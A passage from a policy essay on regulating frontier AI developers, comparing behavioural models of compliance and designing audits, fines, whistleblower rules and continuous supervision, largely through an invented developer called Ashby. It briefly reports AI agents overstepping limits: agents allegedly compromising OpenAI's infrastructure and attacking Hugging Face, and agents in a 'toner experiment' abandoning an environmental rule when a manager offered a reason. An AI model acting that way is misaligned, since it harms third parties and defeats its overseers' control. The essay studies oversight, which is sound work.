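OpenAI had other reasons to pause, though. Bonta had already announced his investigation, and legislators and technical experts were urging the industry to slow down. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents had compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained control of critical systems. If so, the pause protected OpenAI as well as other people, and the company might have paused even if no customer or official had heard of the incidents. A model that exceeds its instructions may be dangerous to the public, but it is also a poor product for customers such as banks.

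### Which model expected both

A behavioural model of the whole episode has to explain why the same company both gave up valuable training time and, if Bonta is right, withheld information from investigators. The table compares six versions of the models. The forecasts about investigators are those given earlier for Ashby, with reputation added in the second row. All the entries were inferred after the events, so none is strictly a prediction.

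| Model | Pausing after a public incident | Answering the subpoena | Fit, if the allegation is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, fine alone | No pause | Gives the minimum | Wrong about the pauses; right about the subpoena |
| Deterrence with reputation | Pauses if the scandal would cost more | Gives the minimum, since outsiders can't judge the answer | Right about both, but only if R is large enough |
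| Social licence | Pauses while the public is watching | Cooperates while the public is watching | Right about the pauses; wrong about the subpoena |
| Symbolic compliance | Makes a visible gesture | Hands over policies and records of procedure | Unclear for the pauses; roughly right about the subpoena |
| Legitimacy | No clear forecast without a law | Volunteers information | Wrong about the subpoena |
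| Optimism | No pause, because staff believe they have control | Answers openly, with misplaced confidence | Wrong about both |

The model of deterrence with reputation fits this case best. A pause is public, so it may win back customers and staff. Answering a subpoena fully is less likely to do so because almost nobody can see how complete the answer is, and the documents might help other states that are suing the company. But the model fits only if R is larger than the cost of the pause, and, as with the voluntary frameworks, nobody measured R in advance.

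People who think an authority is unfair tend to cooperate less, so OpenAI's complaint that the state is singling it out could reconcile the case with legitimacy theory. However, OpenAI made that complaint after the state sued, and the alleged withholding came before, when the company was still promising to help.

The theory that Martinez-Moyano and colleagues developed from American securities firms comes closest to predicting the pauses. It suggests that safety staff gain influence after a public incident. The theory doesn't cover subpoenas, and the pauses would support it only if OpenAI's safety staff had argued for them.

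Although this is only one case, OpenAI's two training pauses disprove the claim that developers never make a large sacrifice without a legal order. The pauses also show that something other than a fine can make a developer stop, though it isn't clear from them what that was. The alleged stonewalling can't yet support the opposite claim, that developers hide what they can, because it remains unproven.

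This case is weak evidence of how often developers behave this way. Even if the five largest developers were a random sample of all developers, and exactly one of them had both paused and withheld evidence, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 0.5% to 72%. They are not a random sample, and OpenAI attracted this attention because it had the most serious known incident. A developer that quietly prevented a similar attack would not appear in the record.

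The lawsuit could reveal more about OpenAI's motives than its public statements have. If the case reaches discovery, the state can request messages from the days before each pause. They might show managers discussing lost customers, angry staff, the attorney general or the danger itself. The models differ on which of these caused the pauses. If the case settles first, the messages may never become public.

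## Regulatory design choices that follow

The lawsuit against OpenAI may end without revealing why the company paused its training, and legislators can't delay drafting until the reason is known. They can start with rules that should improve compliance whether developers respond mainly to fines, public opinion, habit or a sense of duty. Other choices, such as how to cap a fine or whether to reward a good record, help compliance under some behavioural models and harm it under others.

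### Detection before fines

Suppose one law gives Ashby a 5% chance of a $600 million fine for skipping its $30 million test, and another gives it a 50% chance of a $60 million fine. The expected penalties are equal:

5% × $600 million = 50% × $60 million = $30 million

A risk-neutral Ashby that cared only about the fine would behave the same under both laws. The table adds other considerations one at a time.

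| What matters to the decision | 5% chance of $600 million | 50% chance of $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| The fine alone | Expected loss of $30 million | Expected loss of $30 million |
| The fine, plus $100 million of lost business after a sanction | Expected loss of $35 million | Expected loss of $80 million |
| The fine, at a developer that can pay only $100 million | Expected loss of $5 million | Expected loss of $30 million |
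| The head of product's $5 million job, against her $2 million bonus | She expects to lose $250,000 and skips the test | She expects to lose $2.5 million and runs it |
| Rivals' experience, if five developers each skip one test | 23% chance that the regulator catches any of them | 97% chance that the regulator catches any of them |

The last row matters under the optimism model, because a board can easily dismiss a penalty that no developer has ever paid. The legitimacy model's prediction is less certain, because managers may regard a huge fine on one offender in 20 as bad luck rather than justice, but may also resent frequent checks. If Ashby complies only symbolically, more checks will change little unless they examine the work itself. A risk-averse company or manager, however, would fear the rare, enormous fine more.

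Reviews of other industries also found better support for inspections than for fines. The main objection is that inspections, unlike larger fines, cost money. But there are few developers to inspect, and taxpayers need not cover the cost. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, large developers already share the state's cost of administering the law. Fines must still be large enough to be worth avoiding, and California's $1 million cap is far below what Ashby saves.

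### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo and colleagues found that when plants in Gujarat no longer chose and paid their auditors, the auditors became far more honest and the plants then polluted less. Illinois's audit rule is more like Gujarat's old system than the reformed one.

| | Gujarat's reform | Illinois's act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer |
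| Who pays | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer, but not according to the result |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineers, who repeat 20% of the readings without warning | Nobody; the lead auditor signs the report |
| Reward for accuracy | A bonus in the second year | None |
| What the auditor examines | Pollution | Compliance with the act's framework and reporting duties, and internal controls |
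| What the state receives | The auditor's readings | A copy that the developer may redact |

Although the fee can't depend on the result, the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. Suppose Ashby pays its auditor $2 million a year, and a critical report would cut the auditor's chance of keeping the job from 90% to 30%. Writing that report would cost the auditor $1.2 million in expected fees the next year alone.

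The state could remove this pressure by collecting audit fees in the same way as its administrative fees, then drawing each developer's auditor by lot from an approved list. 3ie reports that 233 plants in Gujarat worked under such a system. Under a draft federal law, the "Great American AI Act", the government would license and oversee the auditors, but developers would still hire them (DLA Piper, 2026). Auditors would have more reason to be honest because they could lose their licences, but a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed firm.

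A lottery needs enough auditors to draw from, and few may qualify at first, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, it explains, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Even with only three firms on the list, a lottery would prevent Ashby from dropping the strictest one.

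TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The state could find out how serious this problem is by having two auditors separately examine the same test. If they often disagreed about whether Ashby had kept its promise, the promise would probably be too vague to enforce.

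### Staff who know what happened

Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation raises the chance of detection without adding inspectors. An auditor visits Ashby once a year, but some of its employees know the same day if a test did not take place. This protection also helps under the optimism model, because a warning can reach the board or the state without passing through four managers who each soften it.

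Whistleblower protections differ widely among the three states. New York's act has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. Illinois requires large developers to give anonymous complainants monthly updates on the investigation and to share complaints every quarter with their officers and directors, except those accused in the complaint.

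California's whistleblower protection is narrower than its supporters wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people it covers. Illinois's act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An Ashby engineer who maintains the computers and notices that a test left no logs would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

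Broader whistleblower protection would bring in more mistaken reports and might expose trade secrets or dangerous test results. Letting staff report only to cleared officials would reduce the risk of exposure. Legal protection can't make up for everything a whistleblower might lose. If she owns $3 million of her employer's shares and expects a scandal to cut their value by a fifth, reporting costs her $600,000 even if nobody retaliates. A reward of 30% of California's maximum fine would be $300,000, half of that loss. There is no experiment on whistleblowing at AI developers, so the case for protecting it rests mainly on how much more staff know than outsiders do.

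### Evidence that the work took place

A published framework describes what Ashby plans to do. To learn what Ashby did, the state could require it to keep the raw results of each test, the exact version of the model, a list of the safeguards that were on, and a record of the outside experts' hours. An inspector could then rerun a random fifth of the tests. In Larkfield's case, the list of safeguards would have shown that the low score came from the model's refusals, and a rerun with the refusals removed would have shown how much the model could reveal about pathogens.

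Most of the models support requiring developers to show inspectors their test records. If companies comply because they fear being caught, the rule helps by making skipped tests easier to detect. If they comply only symbolically, it makes a polished document less useful as a substitute for work. A company that tests out of duty already has most of the records. Volkswagen's fraud, which researchers exposed by testing its cars on the road, shows why inspectors also need to do some testing of their own. Illinois moves slightly towards this rule by requiring machine-readable risk summaries so that others can verify a developer's claims more easily, but these are still summaries rather than the test records themselves.

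Record-keeping can also become a formality. Ashby could pay experts for three weeks, give them nothing useful to test, and still have a perfect-looking log of their hours. Rerunning a random selection of tests is therefore more useful than requiring more records. Officials should also examine some of the results at the developer's offices, because a detailed record of how a model helped with a pathogen would be dangerous if it leaked.

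### How to cap a fine

The first choice that depends on the behavioural model is how to cap fines. A law can set the cap as a fixed sum per violation, as the American states do, or as a share of turnover, as the EU does. It could also use the cost of training the company's largest AI model, whether or not the company has released it. SB 1047 would have used a fraction of a similar figure. The table gives the cap for three invented companies under each option and, in brackets, how likely a full fine would have to be before each company would run a $30 million test.

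| Company | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover | Cost of largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: $600 million turnover, $400 million model | $1 million (never) | $18 million (never) | $400 million (7.5%) |
| Ashby: $20 billion turnover, $500 million model | $1 million (never) | $600 million (5%) | $500 million (6%) |
| Conglomerate: $350 billion turnover, $1 billion model | $1 million (never) | $10.5 billion (0.3%) | $1 billion (3%) |

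A cap on fines based on turnover allows only a small penalty for a start-up that has little revenue but spends most of its investors' money on one model, and can allow a disproportionately large one for a conglomerate that earns most of its revenue outside AI. Training cost reflects the size of the AI project more closely. But the state would need to verify how much computing power each developer used and estimate its price, and a small, specialised biology model could be cheap to train and still dangerous.

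The maximum fine matters a great deal if developers respond mainly to fines, but little if they care more about losing customers. If a small fine crowds out their sense of duty, a low maximum may be worse than no fine. A legislature unsure which model is right has some reason to avoid very small fines for serious breaches.

### Executives, good records and rewards

A company's fine may not influence the person who approves a release. British financial law deals with this by making named senior managers responsible for particular areas, with penalties that range from fines to bans from the industry and, in extreme cases, prison. Applied to Ashby's head of product, who has a $2 million bonus at stake and a 10% chance of losing a $5 million job, a personal penalty X would change her decision if

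10% × ($5 million + X) > $2 million

so X would have to exceed $15 million. With a 50% chance of detection, she would run the test without any personal penalty. Studies of other industries offer little evidence that personal liability prevents harm, and an executive who fears it may take care not to learn about problems. If compliance is symbolic, the main result will be more signatures.

Lighter supervision for developers with good records could improve compliance if managers respond to trust or fear losing the privilege. It would be a mistake if a good record meant only that documents were filed on time, because past conduct predicts future conduct poorly when the stakes change. A regulator could limit the damage by reducing a trusted developer's routine filings but not its random checks, and by resetting the record when the developer trains a much more capable model.

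*Regulatory Design, Trust, and Voluntary Compliance* (Feldman, 2025) suggests relying on sanctions where conduct could cause immediate harm to others, and avoiding them where the law depends on people's goodwill and needs them to do more than the minimum. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. A skipped test could contribute to a catastrophe, but noticing that a strange alert is serious depends on the goodwill of whoever reads it. A state could therefore punish skipped tests severely while promising not to fine a developer for an incident that it reports within a day.

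Governments could also reward safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, tax breaks for customers who buy certified AI services, priority in government contracts, and a presidential medal. Arbel compares the research credit to a 1983 US law that gave drug companies tax relief for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel says AI developers also have the money but put too little of it into safety, citing OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team but gave it 1% to 2%.

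Under the deterrence model, losing a reward works like paying a fine. If Ashby would lose a government contract worth $400 million in profit when caught skipping a $30 million test, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it, because the expected loss is $40 million. Rewards may also be easier to pass into law than penalties, and less likely to insult companies that already intend to comply.

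The most serious objection, which Arbel acknowledges, is that officials may not be able to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. He proposes audits and doubts that a company would design elaborate schemes to exploit a modest subsidy. But relabelling research doesn't require an elaborate scheme. If Ashby spends $100 million on safety and $200 million on general reliability, calling all of it safety would raise a 20% credit from $20 million to $60 million without any new research. A credit for independently replicated results would be harder to exploit than one for spending.

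Arbel also argues for using prestige as an incentive, citing a voluntary programme in which OSHA recognises safe workplaces. Participants have injury rates about half their industry's average. However, workplaces must already have good records to join, so the gap doesn't show how much the recognition reduced injuries.

### Detailed rules and credible threats

A detailed rule is easier to enforce than a broad one, as the disputes over xAI's and OpenAI's releases showed. The deterrence model therefore supports writing detailed rules, as does the study of securities firms, which found that most trouble arose in grey areas. But a developer that complies only symbolically can design its test to satisfy the exact wording, and a weak minimum standard that binds only one firm in a supply chain can make the product less safe even if everyone obeys it.

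Broad principles can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, if developers accept their purpose. If developers don't, the industry will decide what the principles mean, as American employers did with civil rights law. Legislators could combine broad principles with specific rules by stating the goal broadly and the required evidence in detail. For example, the law might let Ashby choose how to keep the risk of its model helping an attacker low, but specify how many days outside experts get to test the model and which safeguards must be off during the tests.

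Responsive regulation needs a severe final sanction that companies believe the regulator will use. A regulator that oversees thousands of factories can credibly threaten to close one. Closing one of five AI developers might disrupt hospitals, banks and government departments that depend on its models, so a developer could reasonably expect that no official would do it.

Smaller steps near the top of the pyramid would be more credible. If three weeks' lead over its rivals is worth $500 million to Ashby, an order delaying its next release by three weeks would cost it $500 million without affecting existing customers. Even a 10% chance of such an order makes skipping the test unprofitable. But the order would also give a competitor the lead, and if that competitor is more careless, the public may end up less safe. A rule that applies the same delay to any developer that skips a test would reduce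 this problem but not eliminate it.

### Supervising developers continuously

Bank regulation is a more demanding model. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such banks send examiners daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Examiners can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. They mostly assess whether the bank manages its risks well, and look more closely at its data when something seems wrong.

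At Ashby, examiners might read the monitoring alerts, ask an engineer why he was comfortable closing an alert after ten minutes, and repeat a safety test that had a surprisingly good result. They could do much of this remotely, but should probably examine the model itself at Ashby's offices so that there are fewer copies to steal. At the Federal Reserve's ratio, five developers would need 75 to 100 examiners and ten would need 150 to 200, more than the EU's whole AI Office employs.

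One reason to supervise developers continuously is that they can lose control of a model at any time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no release was due, and a yearly audit could easily miss the weeks in which such a failure occurs. Developers can also manipulate predictable reports more easily than answers to unexpected questions. California alleges that OpenAI withheld information from state investigators. An examiner who already had access to the logs would have depended much less on the company's answers.

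The biggest risk is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. An examiner may hope for a well-paid job at Ashby, or come to think like the clever, confident people she meets there every day. Supervision makes this worse because examiners have wide discretion and much of their work is confidential. Familiarity can also dull their judgment. After 20 harmless alerts, an examiner may dismiss the 21st as quickly as Ashby's staff do.

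Bank and nuclear regulators have found ways to reduce capture. They can move examiners to another company at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and have outsiders review their work. They can also examine the same subject at every company at the same time, which makes unusual leniency towards one company easier to spot. In AI, a long waiting period may deter the best candidates, since a few developers employ many of the experts. The risk of capture is a reason to keep the random reruns and independent auditors even if examiners are present all year.

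### When AI does the compliance work

AI could make all this supervision cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI agents to run safety evaluations, watch for incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. A rule that would be too expensive today might be reasonable in a few years, especially for smaller developers that can't easily afford a compliance department.

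One proposal is for some laws to include an "automatability trigger", which delays a duty until software can do most of the compliance work. In the proposal's example, a law restricts the export of models that would help an amateur engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after an official finds a tool that can identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model. The tool must also be available to every company on fair terms.

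O'Keefe and Frazier accept that a dangerous model might arrive before the tool, in which case the law would start too late. They expect the trigger to encourage companies to develop compliance software, because it would give them a market. A developer that dislikes the rule would have the opposite incentive and might keep a suitable tool to itself. Someone trying to build a model that can engineer pathogens could also use the tool to measure their progress.

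Automation is likely to reduce some compliance costs more than others. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish the cost of paperwork from the cost of changing a product, and note that software can't shorten a waiting period set by law. Suppose automation cuts the cost of Ashby's framework from $200,000 to $2,000. Of the $30 million test, $25 million pays for outside experts and a delay that software can't shorten, while the other $5 million falls to $500,000. The framework is now 99% cheaper, but the test is only 15% cheaper. Ashby still saves $25.5 million by skipping the test, and it can produce a much longer report to cover the omission.

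For this reason, regulators should be cautious about another of O'Keefe and Frazier's suggestions, to inspect companies less often if they use approved compliance software. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny this benefit to companies that mislead the software, but regulators need inspections to find them. Regulators should also control the software's instructions. In the toner experiment, many AI agents stopped following an environmental rule once a manager or the board gave them a reason to, and a compliance agent that answers to Ashby's head of product might do the same.

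### Rules that test themselves

Nobody knows how much any of these rules would change developers' conduct. Feldman describes a study of 689,693 pharmacy customers in which experts failed to predict which text message would persuade the most people to get a flu vaccination. Feldman concludes that regulation needs better theory. In the meantime, legislators can write rules whose effects officials can measure.

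Random audits are the simplest way to estimate how often a developer's work falls short. Officials choose at random which tests and alerts to check, because checks prompted by suspicion will exaggerate the problem. They can still investigate suspicious cases, as long as they record them separately.

Starting a rule at different times for different developers would help show what the rule changed. Illinois will begin its audits in 2028 for all the large developers it then covers, so if testing improves that year, the cause could instead be a new technology or a scandal. If five developers started in a random order, a few months apart, and each improved just after its own start date, coincidence would be a poor explanation. There are 120 possible orders, so if the rule had no effect, the true order would fit the improvements better than every other order less than 1% of the time. Splitting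 the five into two early starters and three late ones allows only ten arrangements, so the true one could fit best by chance 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

Developers with early dates would complain that their rivals gained an advantage, and those with late dates might prepare in advance or copy the others. Assigning the dates by lottery and keeping the gaps between them short would make the scheme fairer, but short gaps leave less time for the rule's effect to appear.

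Officials could also publish forecasts before a rule takes effect. For instance, an agency might give a 70% chance that at least four of the five largest developers will lengthen their outside testing within a year of the first audits. An agency may be tempted to hedge, or developers may change their conduct because they read the forecast. The agency could reduce both problems by asking several outside specialists for sealed forecasts and publishing them all a year later.

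Measurements are of little use if nobody has to act on them. Illinois's emergency management agency must recommend updates to the act, "if any", in its yearly report on incidents, but it may recommend none, and legislators may ignore its recommendations. A stronger duty to revise would set the response in advance. For example, the act could say that if random reruns confirm fewer than 80% of developers' test results in any year, the state will choose the auditors from the next year on. A narrow automatic change is safer than reopening the whole law, because lobbyists might try to weaken the act whenever it came up for revision.

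### Learning from a handful of developers

With only five to ten companies, a regulator can learn more by observing each of them many times. Suppose it supervises eight developers. Every month, it rechecks ten randomly chosen alerts at each one and records a failure if staff closed any of them without a proper investigation. At the start of the month, it also tosses a coin for each developer and, if the coin lands heads, announces that staff there will have to explain their decisions to an examiner in person.

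If this requirement cut the monthly failure rate from 40% to 20%, the regulator would need roughly 78 months of data with it and 78 without it, counting each developer's months separately. Eight developers would provide that in about 20 months, and five in about 31. The earlier example of late incident reports needed the same number of observations, which five developers would have taken almost 32 years to supply. Each developer is also compared with itself, so a permanently careless company can't distort the result by always being in the same group.

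However, consecutive months at the same developer are similar, and staff who learn to investigate properly in March may keep doing so in April. If three consecutive months provided only as much information as one independent month, the comparison would take almost five years with eight developers. The regulator could reduce the carry-over by keeping each condition in place for a quarter and ignoring the first few weeks, but it would then have fewer periods to compare.

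The findings might not apply to a ninth developer, but the regulator is mainly interested in the eight it supervises. It would learn about alerts and tests, but catastrophes are too rare to study this way. It also could not fairly choose at random whether to fine Ashby $1 million or $600 million for a violation, so the effect of very large fines would remain much harder to measure than the effect of checking more often.
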